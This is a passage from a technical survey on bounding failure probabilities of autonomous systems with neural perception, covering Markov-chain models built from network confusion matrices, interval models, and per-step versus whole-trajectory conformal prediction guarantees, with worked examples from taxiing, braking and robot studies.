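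The guarantee also depends on how $F$ is defined. The version that is easiest to compute in advance assumes that the original controller will run without the safety correction for the next $H$ units of time. The theorem then guarantees that the system is usually in states from which the original controller would keep it safe, even though the corrected controller is the one running. Defining $F$ for the corrected controller avoids this mismatch, but the correction itself depends on $F$.

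Finally, the theorem assumes that the controller can always find an action that meets the condition. After a crash, $F$ is zero and no action can raise it, so the condition fails for that run. The result therefore suits recoverable violations, such as drifting out of a lane, better than collisions.

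## How do per-frame error rates become the failure probability of a closed loop?

The burst calculations treated a violation as a fixed number of misses in a row. In a closed loop, the effect of an error also depends on where the machine is, and the error may move the machine to a place where further errors are more likely. Engineers therefore combine the network's error rates with models of the controller and the machine's motion in a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. They can then calculate the probability of a violation within any number of steps.

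### From test images to a Markov chain

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A violation occurs when the distance exceeds 8 metres or the angle exceeds 35 degrees.

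The method requires a finite number of states, so the distance is divided into five bands and the heading into three, giving 15 safe states. An additional error state represents all violations.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then ran the network on 11,108 test images with known true states and counted how often it gave each answer for each true state. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each answer. For the heading, the result is:

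| True heading | Images | Network: straight | Network: turned one way | Network: turned the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (within about 12 degrees) | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Turned one way | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Turned the other way | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Let $\alpha(s,y)$ be the probability that the network outputs $y$ when the true state is $s$. With the control policy $\pi$ and the dynamics $f$ as before, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step is

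$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y} \alpha(s,y)\,\big[f(s,\pi(y)) = s'\big],$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if output $y$ would take the system from $s$ to $s'$, and 0 otherwise.

The error state is absorbing, meaning the chain never leaves it, so the probability of being there after $T$ steps is the probability of a violation at any step up to $T$. Raising the matrix $P$ to the power $T$ gives this probability, which model-checking programs such as PRISM can compute. The calculation counts each failed run only once, so it doesn't need a union bound.

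The size of the chain depends on the number of states, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks far too large for formal verification. However, every probability is an estimate from test images. In the table, the network never mistook an aircraft turned one way for one turned the other way, so that mistake has probability zero in the chain. But if its true probability were 0.14%, 2,101 independent images would still contain no such mistake about one time in twenty. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also compute a confidence interval for the final violation probability, based on the number of images used to estimate each row.

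### The long-run rate is an eigenvalue

Let $Q$ be the part of $P$ that covers moves between safe states, and let the row vector $x$ contain the probability of starting in each safe state. A run that is still safe after $T$ steps has made $T$ moves inside $Q$, so

$$S_T = x\,Q^T\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $Q^T$ is the $T$-th power of $Q$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that adds up the result.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, give an example with two safe states:

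$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

From state 1, the system stays where it is with probability 0.6, moves to state 2 with probability 0.2 and has a violation with probability 0.2. From state 2, the probability of a violation is 0.1. (One move in their example covers a whole segment of operation, but the arithmetic is the same for a single control cycle.)

If every run starts in state 1, the hazard of the first move is 0.2. Of the runs that survive it, three quarters are in state 1 and one quarter in state 2, so the second hazard is 0.175. The next two are 0.161 and 0.153. If every run starts in state 2, the hazards rise instead, from 0.1 to 0.122 and 0.133. Both sequences converge to 0.144, because the surviving runs settle into the same mixture of 43.8% in state 1 and 56.2% in state 2. Once they have this mixture, each further move removes 14.4% of them and leaves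 the mixture unchanged:

$$(0.438,\ 0.562)\,Q = 0.856 \times (0.438,\ 0.562).$$

A number that a matrix multiplies some vector by, without changing the vector's direction, is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The eigenvalues of $Q$ are 0.856 and 0.444. Any starting mixture is a combination of the two corresponding vectors, and the part that belongs to 0.444 soon becomes negligible. In general,

$$S_T \approx c\,\lambda^T,$$

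where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $Q$ and $c$ depends on the start. In the example $c$ is 0.86 from state 1 and 1.11 from state 2. The long-run hazard is $1-\lambda$, and the chance of never violating halves about every 4.5 moves.

The approximation requires that the system can get from every safe state to every other, and that it doesn't cycle through them in a fixed order. If the chain has parts that never mix, such as bright and dark runs whose lighting never changes, $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of the safest part. Runs in the more dangerous parts fail early, as the faulty machines did in the hidden-fault example, so $\lambda$ describes the runs that remain and may poorly predict failures in the first thousand steps.

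### Segments in an unknown order

Conditions often change during a run. Watson and colleagues summarise each segment, such as 20 steps in the dark, by a matrix $A$ and a column $b$. The entries of $b$ are the probabilities of a violation during the segment from each starting state, and $A$ gives the probabilities of ending it in each safe state. Two segments in a row have the summary

$$(A_1A_2,\ \ b_1 + A_1b_2),$$

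since a run can have a violation in the first segment, or survive it and have one in the second. Computing the summaries for the taxiing system took about 80 seconds, after which sequences of any length cost almost nothing. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse 64 bright segments directly.

When nobody knows the order of the segments in advance, no single matrix product describes the run. Watson and colleagues then look for a set of distributions over the safe states that is invariant. If the system starts a segment with a distribution in the set, then the runs that survive the segment must again have a distribution in the set, whichever type of segment it was. Suppose also that, from any distribution in the set, every type of segment has a violation probability of at most $e$. Over $k$ segments in any order,

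$$P(\text{violation}) \le 1-(1-e)^k.$$

This follows from the product formula because the average hazard among surviving runs is at most $e$ in every segment. Certificates, which a later section covers, serve a similar purpose for systems with continuous states.

The set of all distributions is always invariant, and its $e$ is the risk from the worst state, 0.2 in the two-state example. A smaller invariant set can have a lower $e$. Watson and colleagues use the set of distributions in which neither state has a probability above 0.7, which is invariant. The preprint gives its risk per segment as 0.15, which is too low, because the risk at the distribution (0.7, 0.3) is $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.17$. A bound of 0.15 is correct for the set in which state 1 has a probability of at most 0.5, which is also invariant.

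| Starting distributions covered | Risk per segment | Survival over ten segments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | at least 0.107 |
| Neither state above 0.7 | 0.17 | at least 0.155 |
| State 1 at most 0.5 | 0.15 | at least 0.197 |
| The long-run mixture only | 0.144 | 0.21 |

The exact survival probability from (0.7, 0.3) is 0.198, so the rule's 0.155 is about a fifth too low. The gap can be far larger when the segments differ a lot. Watson and colleagues also model a small racing car on a track made of straights, left turns and right turns. From a good start, the exact probability of failing somewhere in four consecutive left turns is 0.338. The lowest risk per segment for which they found a useful invariant set covering all three types was 0.74, which only guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.995 over four segments. Without left turns, the lowest risk per segment was 0.13.

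### Taxiing in the light and in the dark

Watson and colleagues split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and built a separate chain for each. The network identified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. Its errors in the dark were also skewed to one side. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight, the network classified this state correctly in 499 dark images, but classified the aircraft as turned in one particular direction in 621. The corresponding counts for bright images were 964 and 44.

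The table gives the probability of a violation within 40 steps. Each entry assumes that the system begins in the given start with probability at least 0.9, and that the remaining probability falls on whichever starting states make a violation most likely.

| Lighting in steps 1–20 and 21–40 | Start on the centre line, pointing straight | Start near the right-hand edge |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
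| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Redrawn at every step | 0.307 | 0.399 |

In the last row, a single chain uses all the images together, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did. This is equivalent to drawing the lighting at random at every step, so the sun may set and rise several times a second. If $w$ is the share of bright images, the two calculations are

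$$\big(w\,P_{\text{bright}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{dark}}\big)^T \quad\text{and}\quad w\,P_{\text{bright}}^T + (1-w)\,P_{\text{dark}}^T,$$

the first for lighting that changes at random and the second for lighting that stays the same throughout each run. For $T = 1$ they agree, which is why a test on single images can't tell them apart.

Redrawing gives a violation probability ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the true value for a dark one. The average over many runs is less affected. The heading accuracies imply that about 57% of the images are dark. If the same share of runs were dark throughout, the average risk over 40 steps would be about 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. The gap between the two averages grows over longer runs. If every block of 40 steps carried the same risk, the pooled chain would predict a violation in 84% of 200-step runs, while constant lighting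 would give about 62% (98% of the dark runs and 14% of the bright ones). This rough extrapolation shows the same pattern as a fleet that mixes faulty and sound machines.

The invariant-set rule covers lighting that changes between segments in any order. For 20-step segments, Watson and colleagues find a set with a risk of 0.306 per segment, which guarantees a survival probability of only 0.026 over ten segments, or 200 steps. The rule also covers fewer starts than the table. It limits the probability of a violation over two dark segments to at most 0.518, but the table has 0.551 for a start on the centre line, so some distributions that count as a good start lie outside the invariant set. For bright segments alone, they prove a risk of 0.01 per segment, which guarantees a survival probability of at least 0.90 after ten segments, again only for starts inside a stricter set.

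Watson and colleagues warn that the computed probabilities come from very simplified models. The chains also use the observed frequencies as if they were exact, so sampling error in a row of the confusion matrix affects every figure in the table.

### Allowing for sampling error and for coarse states

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each estimated probability with a range. In its emergency braking example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle, a network detects or misses the obstacle in each frame, and the controller brakes only in cycles with a detection. A violation means coming within 5 metres of the obstacle.

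They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the detection probability in each one. These intervals contain the true probability at least as often as their stated confidence level. To get confidence $1-\alpha$ in the whole model, they give each of the $n$ intervals confidence $1-\alpha/n$. By the union bound, all the intervals then contain their true probabilities together with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Because the union bound is over bins, the correction doesn't grow with the length of the run.

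An interval for the bin's average is not enough, because the detection probability changes within the bin. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to all the data, measure how much it varies across the bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends. In their synthetic test, the detection probability is

$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1(d-35)}}$$

at distance $d$ in metres, which falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. A bin covering this stretch would need widening by 0.24 on each side however much data it contained. Narrower bins need less widening, but they contain fewer frames, so their confidence intervals are wider.

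The result is an interval Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which some transitions have ranges instead of exact probabilities and others are left as open choices. A model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of safety that these ranges and choices allow. If the intervals and the model of the car's motion are both conservative, the true probability lies between these bounds.

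Cleaveland and colleagues tested this with the object detector YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator. They collected 181,000 frames from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s, then ran the braking system on 500 approaches from 50 metres at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the true crash probability. Their method's range contained this entire interval for every bin width. The method without widening worked only for narrow bins, and the version with plain frequencies and no intervals never contained the true value.

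The confidence intervals treat frames as independent, although each approach contributed about 360 of them. With five-metre bins, each bin has roughly 4,300 frames, about nine from each approach. Treating them as independent gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points around a detection probability of one half, at 95% confidence for the whole model. If the nine frames from each approach always agreed, the bin would in effect have 500 observations, and the margin should be about 7 points. The proof also assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their studies and leave a theoretical treatment to future work.

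### Checking the model in a new environment

A model built from images of one place may be wrong elsewhere. Peper and colleagues build a similar interval model and test whether it still fits when the environment changes. They collect new runs and, starting from a uniform prior, compute for each state a probability distribution over the network's true error rates in the new environment. The share of that distribution inside the model's intervals is the confidence that the model is valid for that state.

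Peper and colleagues mainly test their method on a simulated agent that must reach a waypoint from noisy estimates of its position. In four sets of runs from the original environment, the agent always succeeded and the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the estimates had a large constant bias, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50%, and the confidence was always zero. They left out milder shifts because they could not tell whether those still fitted the model, so the test does not show how well the method detects small changes.

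The reported confidence is the median over states, chosen instead of the minimum because states with few observations produce very low values. But a safety proof uses all the states that a run may visit, and the probability that every interval is correct cannot exceed the confidence for the worst state. A median of 0.78 is therefore useful for detecting change, but it does not give 78% confidence in the proof.

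The model's states also have to be small enough. In one comparison using the same agent, the proven probability of reaching the waypoint safely was 0.036 with tiles one unit wide, 0.695 with 0.75-unit tiles and 0.9998 with half-unit tiles. A low proven probability may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous system.

### When errors persist in the same state

All these chains draw a new network output at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, so the errors are independent given the states. Cleaveland and colleagues' synthetic detection curve can illustrate how much this assumption matters. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle from 50 metres at 20 m/s, and its network processes ten frames a second. If the network misses the obstacle in all 11 frames from 50 to 30 metres, the car must then brake at 8 m/s² to stop 5 metres short of it. With independent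 draws, the probability of 11 misses is 0.3%.

Suppose instead that the network starts to detect each obstacle at a different distance and then detects it in every later frame. With a suitable spread of these distances, the share of obstacles detected at each distance follows the same curve. But the probability that the car reaches 30 metres without a detection is now 38%, more than a hundred times higher. Both cases have the same confusion matrix at every distance, so more test frames or narrower bins would not distinguish them.

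Intervals help a little because the model checker may choose a different detection probability within the interval at every step. The bound therefore holds even when errors depend on the past, as long as the probability of detection given the whole history stays inside the interval. Mild dependence may therefore be harmless. In the example, however, an obstacle still undetected at 32 metres has only an 11% chance of detection at 30 metres, compared with 62% for obstacles in general. An interval wide enough to include both would give a very weak bound. Cleaveland and colleagues' synthetic test can't reveal this problem because it draws detections independently. Their simulator study uses a real detector, and its results are reassuring for that setting, but the obstacle was always the same red Toyota Prius.

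Păsăreanu and colleagues say they assume independent images from a distribution that never changes, and they call relaxing this assumption an important task for future research. The assumption matters most in their run-time guard, a check that accepts 82.1% of images. When the check rejects an image, the system takes another, up to a set number of times, before it aborts. If rejections were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.6%. But if the check rejects an image because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next two as well, so the probability of three in a row could be as high as 17.9%.

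Watson and colleagues remove one persistent cause of errors by giving the lighting its own chains. They still assume that the network's output depends only on the lighting and the state, so someone would have to think of any other cause, such as a wet surface or a dirty lens, add it as a condition, and label the images for it. Peper and colleagues draw the environment afresh at every step. They collect whole runs for validation but reduce them to counts for each state, so a new environment with the same error rates but much longer bursts of errors would pass. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a network that outputs a set of possible states instead of one, but the probabilities of the different sets again depend only on the true state.

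Engineers can add the previous output to the state, which turns each row of the matrix into a burst model and requires sequential test data. They can also avoid a probability model of perception. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead bounds the network's error and uses that bound to compute every state the system could reach up to a fixed horizon. If the bound holds at every step of a run, the order of the errors doesn't matter.

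## Does a conformal guarantee cover one step or the whole trajectory?

An error bound that holds at every step of a run has to come from data. Many recent papers obtain one by conformal prediction, which uses a predictor's errors on held-out runs to construct regions that contain the true value with a chosen probability. In the standard method, that probability applies to one prediction at one step. Engineers can extend it to a whole run, but this requires more data or larger regions.

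### Scores, ranks and exchangeability

Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and its designer wants a circle around the prediction that contains the pedestrian's true position with probability 0.95. Split conformal prediction starts with $n$ recorded runs that played no part in training the predictor, the calibration trajectories. For each one, the designer computes a score, here the distance between the predicted and the true position at the one-second mark. She sorts the scores and uses as the radius the one with rank

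$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha = 0.05$ is the tolerated probability of a miss and the brackets round up. With 99 calibration trajectories, the radius is the 95th smallest score.

The guarantee assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which means every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has probability 0.05. Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* that this argument does not require an accurate predictor. A poor predictor produces a larger circle with the same coverage.

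The rank can't be higher than $n$, so the method needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration trajectories. For $\alpha = 0.05$ the minimum is 19, and with exactly 19 trajectories the radius is the largest score.

The 0.95 is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs. Once the designer has chosen her set, the true coverage is a fixed number that may be above or below 0.95. Across calibration sets, the true coverage follows a Beta distribution that depends only on $n$ and $\alpha$ (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*). With 19 calibration trajectories, it is below 0.90 for 13.5% of sets. With 1,999, it is within one percentage point of 0.95 for about 95% of sets.

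Steps from a single run cannot replace separate runs as calibration data. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues calibrated a one-step predictor for a simulated system with a target coverage of 97.5%. Average coverage was 97.5% when they used independent samples from the system's long-run distribution, but 92.5% when they used consecutive steps of one run. The standard deviation of coverage across repetitions rose from 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points.

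In *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, Lee and Matni (2024) bound the probability of a miss when a designer has data from only one run. If the system settles into a steady pattern, samples far apart in time are nearly independent, and the probability of a miss is at most the target plus an extra term that shrinks as the run gets longer. For a run of 100,000 steps in which samples 100 steps apart are practically independent, their formula adds about 0.087 at 95% confidence, so a target of 0.05 becomes a bound of 0.137. They know of no method for dependent data that avoids such a term without strong assumptions about the structure of the data.

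### A separate radius for each step

A planner needs a prediction of the pedestrian's position at every step of its horizon. The simplest approach is to repeat the calibration for each step, which gives a series of circles that usually grow with time. Each circle contains the pedestrian at its own step with probability 0.95, but this marginal guarantee does not cover the whole trajectory. If misses at different steps were independent, the chance that all of 100 circles contain the pedestrian would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The union bound gives no guarantee here, because it only limits the probability of at least one miss to $100 \times 0.05 = 5$, and a probability can never exceed 1.

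Vu and Nguyen (2026), in *Safe-Ballbot*, use one radius per step for a simulated robot that balances on a ball and steers around moving obstacles. The robot replans ten times a second, and each plan covers 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. They enlarge every predicted obstacle by a radius with $\alpha = 0.1$. This radius grows from 1.7 cm at the start of the plan to 18 cm after one second and 61 cm after 2.5 seconds. On test data, the circles at each step contained the obstacle in 89.3% to 91.0% of cases. Vu and Nguyen state that the guarantee holds only for each step separately. In 30 random crossings, the radii eliminated the collisions that occurred when the planner treated a constant-velocity prediction as exact, but in an endless run on a closed path the radii only reduced the collisions.

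*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lets a planner choose a different confidence $c_t$ at each point of its path, and proves that the chance of a miss anywhere on the path is at most the sum of the $1-c_t$. However, it defines the confidence of a point as the share of calibration runs whose prediction error was no larger than the point's distance from the nearest predicted obstacle. A point with more clearance than any recorded error therefore gets a confidence of 1, and a path made only of such points appears to have no risk. With 999 calibration runs, conformal prediction supports a confidence of only 0.999 at such a point, so the correct bound over 100 such points is 0.1.

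### Covering the whole run

The first repair is to calibrate each step at level $\alpha/T$, which is 0.0005 for 95% coverage of 100 steps. This requires at least $T/\alpha - 1$ calibration trajectories, or 1,999 in this example. An hour of video at thirty frames a second would require about 2.2 million recorded hours at the same coverage. Vu and Nguyen mention this repair for their robot, where 25 steps at a total level of 0.1 need 249 trajectories. They recorded 200 independent trajectories and took 20 prediction instants from each, so they would have enough scores but too few independent trajectories.

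The second repair is to give each calibration trajectory one score, its largest error over the run. Errors usually grow along the horizon, so the designer first divides the error $e_t$ at each step by a typical size $\sigma_t$ for that step:

$$S = \max_{1 \le t \le T} \frac{e_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

If the conformal radius for $S$ is $q$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every error $e_t$ in a new run is below $q\sigma_t$. The number of calibration trajectories needed does not depend on their length, so 19 are enough for $\alpha = 0.05$ whether they last 100 steps or 100,000. The designer has to set the $\sigma_t$ from separate data, because scales fitted to the calibration runs would fit those runs better than the new one.

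The table compares the methods for 100 steps and $\alpha = 0.05$. The radii assume Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a large calibration set.

| Calibration | Fewest trajectories | Guaranteed coverage of all 100 steps | Radius if errors are independent | Radius if a run has the same error at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% misses at each step | 19 | none | 1.96σ | 1.96σ |
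| 0.05% misses at each step | 1,999 | 95% | 3.48σ | 3.48σ |
| 5% of runs with any miss | 19 | 95% | 3.47σ | 1.96σ |

With independent errors, the per-step correction and the whole-run score give almost the same radius, about 1.8 times the per-step one. With persistent errors, the whole-run score needs no enlargement, because a run that is within its circle at one step is within it at every step. The per-step correction still enlarges the radius in this case.

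Ren and colleagues (2023) were early users of whole-sequence calibration in robotics. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, a language model proposes a robot's next action, and the robot asks a person when more than one option remains plausible. Ren and colleagues score each calibration task by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) cites that planner as a source for its trajectory-level calibration.

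### Radii in a five-step comparison

Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues propose a third route that needs only one radius. They calibrate the one-step error on independent samples from the system's invariant distribution, which is the distribution of states that the dynamics leave unchanged from step to step. They then bound how much the predictor can amplify an earlier error. If its outputs never differ by more than $L$ times the difference between its inputs, the error after $j$ steps is at most

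$$q\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{j-1}),$$

provided that every one-step error so far was below $q$. The union bound limits the probability that one of them was not, so the guarantee for $k$ steps is $1-k\alpha$.

They compared this with five other methods over five steps, at $\alpha = 0.025$. The last column is the radius averaged over the steps.

| Method | Coverage at step 5 | Coverage of all five steps | Average radius |
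|---|---|---|---|
| One-step radius reused at every step | 54.5% | 35.2% | 0.129 |
| Invariant-measure method | 89.4% | 89.1% | 0.386 |
| Separate radius for each step | 97.5% | 88.7% | 2.327 |
| Largest error over the run | 99.4% | 97.5% | 3.014 |
| Online adjustment by a feedback controller | 97.5% | 90.6% | 2.525 |
| Online adjustment from recent errors | 97.5% | 89.0% | 2.494 |

In the third row, each radius covers its own step 97.5% of the time, but 11.3% of runs have at least one miss in five steps, close to the union bound of 12.5%.

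The eightfold difference in radius between the second and fourth rows is misleading. In the simulated system, a variable receives a push of size 3 whenever a rotating angle passes through a narrow sector, which happens on 2.2% of steps. This is just under the one-step allowance of 2.5%, so the invariant-measure method can use a radius too small to include the pushes. But about 11% of five-step runs contain a push, and the method fails to cover 10.9% of runs. The largest-error method is designed to cover 97.5% of runs, so its radius must be large enough to include a push.

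The advantage largely disappears when both methods give the same guarantee. The invariant-measure method guarantees 87.5% coverage over five steps, with a widest radius of about 0.65. Since 89.1% of runs stay within that radius throughout, the largest-error method would have needed a radius no larger than that for a target of 87.5%. Both methods leave out the runs with an error more than twenty times the usual one-step radius, because a conformal guarantee limits how often the truth falls outside the region, but not how far outside.

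The method also depends on the system being in a steady regime. A car closing in on a broken-down van is in a transient state, and samples from its long-run driving would contain few such approaches.

### Regions of the state instead of steps in time

Perception errors often depend more on where the machine is than on elapsed time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* therefore splits the tolerated failure probability between regions of the state space. For each region, a trajectory's score is its largest error while inside that region. The union bound is then taken over the regions, so the number of trajectories needed doesn't depend on the length of the run. If a total of 0.05 is split equally between seven regions, at least 139 trajectories are needed.

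The experiment used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and a verifier used the error bounds to compute every position the car could reach over 90 steps. The method used 500 trajectories to choose the regions and another 1,500 for calibration. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets totaled 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of a rival method that scales errors by time step. The bounds held on 95.2% of test runs with seven regions and 94.2% with the rival method, against a target of 95%.

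The regions helped only when there were enough of them; with two, the reachable sets were far larger than the rival's (9.5 at best). More regions also mean more cases for the verifier to check, and the seven-region analysis took 256 hours of computing against 48. The blur was new to the network but present in both the calibration and test runs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when conditions change after calibration.

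### A long-run share of misses

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability. It adjusts the radius during operation, widening it after a miss and narrowing it after a success. The method keeps a working level $\alpha_t$, uses it in place of $\alpha$ to compute the next radius from past errors, and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if step $t$ was a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

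$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

When $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, the region becomes the whole space, so no miss is possible and $\alpha_t$ rises again. When $\alpha_t$ reaches one, the region is empty, so a miss is certain and $\alpha_t$ falls. $\alpha_t$ therefore stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, and the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of errors.

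With $\alpha = \eta = 0.05$ and 100,000 steps, just under an hour at thirty steps a second, the share of misses is within 0.0002 of 0.05, which means between 4,980 and 5,020 misses. The bound is two-sided, so an hour without misses is impossible. Every success raises the level by 0.0025, and after at most about 420 successes in a row (14 seconds) the region has shrunk to nothing and the next step is a miss. The guarantee therefore doesn't bound the probability of at least one miss, which is 1 over a long run. A miss doesn't always cause a violation, but a safety argument that needs the region to hold at every step can't use this guarantee.

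The feedback limits bursts of misses if the region's radius has no cap. From the starting level of 0.05, two misses in a row bring the level below zero, and the region then contains every position. But no plan can avoid an obstacle that might be anywhere, so practical systems cap the radius, and a burst can then last as long as the errors exceed the cap.

Cao and Bansal combine such a cap with trajectory calibration. Their robots use a world model, a network that predicts a compressed description of the next camera images. A safety filter compares each prediction with what the cameras then record, and adaptive conformal inference turns the errors into a radius. The filter takes over if the most dangerous outcome within that radius looks unsafe. To set the cap, they first find the error that only a share $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of the steps exceed in each calibration run, and then apply conformal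 prediction to these values at level $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$.

An error can exceed the capped radius only by exceeding the adaptive radius or the cap. So, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ over new runs,

$$\text{share of steps missed} \le \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

The simulated robot-arm experiment used $\alpha = 0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$, $\alpha_{\text{cal}} = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.05$. For a run of 1,000 steps, the theorem then allows up to 317 misses in 95% of runs and any number in the other 5%. The guarantee covers the whole trajectory, but it limits the share of misses in a run rather than ruling them out.

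The experimental results are stronger than the theorem. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded runs of a real arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and counted how many failures each filter would have prevented. When the camera images lagged by ten steps, their filter would have prevented about twice as many failures as the best competitor. They nevertheless state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

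### Many episodes, one calibration set

With whole-run calibration, the risk of a miss compounds over episodes instead of steps. If a delivery robot's regions hold throughout a trip with probability 0.95, it has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 independent trips without a miss. Replanning also compounds the risk within a trip, as in the ten-roads example.

The trips are not independent if they all use the same calibration set. With 19 calibration trajectories, the radius is the largest of 19 scores. All 100 new trips stay inside it if the largest of the 119 scores belongs to a calibration trajectory, which has probability 19/119, or 16%. This is higher than the 0.6% for independent trips because one unusually large calibration error widens the radius for every later trip. But about one calibration set in 22 has a true coverage below 0.85, so every trip by every robot that uses that set has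 more than a 15% chance of a miss. With 1,999 calibration trajectories, the true coverage hardly varies between sets, and the chance of 100 trips without a miss falls to 0.7%, close to the independent figure.

To cover all 100 trips with probability 0.95, the designer can keep the largest score as the radius and collect 1,900 trajectories, the smallest $n$ that satisfies $n/(n+100) \ge 0.95$. The number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to the number of trips, so no finite set of trajectories is enough to cover an unlimited number of trips.

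A designer who wants assurance about her own calibration set, rather than an average over calibration sets, can use the stricter guarantee that Lee and Matni call training-conditional. It requires true coverage of at least 0.95 for all but a small share of calibration sets. If the radius is the largest score, 59 trajectories are enough to achieve this with 95% confidence, about three times the minimum for the average guarantee.

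### When the controller reacts to the regions

Calibration assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, but a robot that keeps clear of the conformal regions moves differently from the robot that produced the data. Pedestrians may walk in front of a robot that gives them plenty of room and hesitate in front of one that does not, so wider regions could make the recorded prediction errors unrepresentative. The radii also depend on the setting, even without such a reaction. When Vu and Nguyen confined their obstacles to an arena, the obstacles moved differently, and the recalibrated radius at 2.5 seconds was 72 cm instead of 61 cm.

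Tabbara and colleagues ran into the problem when they simulated a car overtaking one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. An ordinary controller drove until a learned function predicted danger, then a learned safe controller took over. Since the function could overestimate safety, they used conformal prediction to calculate a correction and subtracted it from the function's output. But the calibration runs had used the uncorrected function, so the deployed car switched controllers earlier than the car in those runs and entered states that the data did not represent.

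With the ordinary controller alone, the vehicle collided or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. The table shows the correction and violation rate for five trained versions of the safe controller at $\alpha = 0.06$, again in 50 trials.

| Version | Correction | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

All five were safer than the ordinary controller, but violations increased as the switch became more cautious. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that an early switch activates the safe controller far from danger, in states that were rare in its training. Another explanation is that a large correction is a sign of a poor function, and these trials can't distinguish between the two explanations.

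Their remedy is a second calibration. They freeze the complete system, including the corrected switch, run it from $N$ new starting states, and count the $k$ runs that enter a failure state at any time. The estimated probability that a further run is safe throughout is $(N-k)/(N+1)$. With 2 failures in 50 runs, this is 0.94, with a lower limit of 0.88 at 95% confidence. The result covers whole runs of the system as deployed and doesn't depend on whether the first calibration was valid. If the designer later changes the switching threshold, she needs a full new set of runs.

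The Mountain Car study avoids this problem because the researchers recorded the runs with the same controller that they verified, and only the verifier used the error regions. Cao and Bansal's filter does react to its regions, and they acknowledge that this can break the exchangeability their theorem assumes if the calibration runs contain no recovery manoeuvres. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues similarly warn that, in their method, a new control policy can change the long-run distribution of states from which the calibration samples came.

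## Can one certificate bound violation over the whole run?

Conformal methods need recorded runs that resemble the runs to come. An engineer who knows the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances can bound the chance of a violation without recordings. She chooses a function, called a certificate, that gives every state a danger score, and works out how much the score can rise on average in one step. From that one-step property she gets a bound for the whole run.

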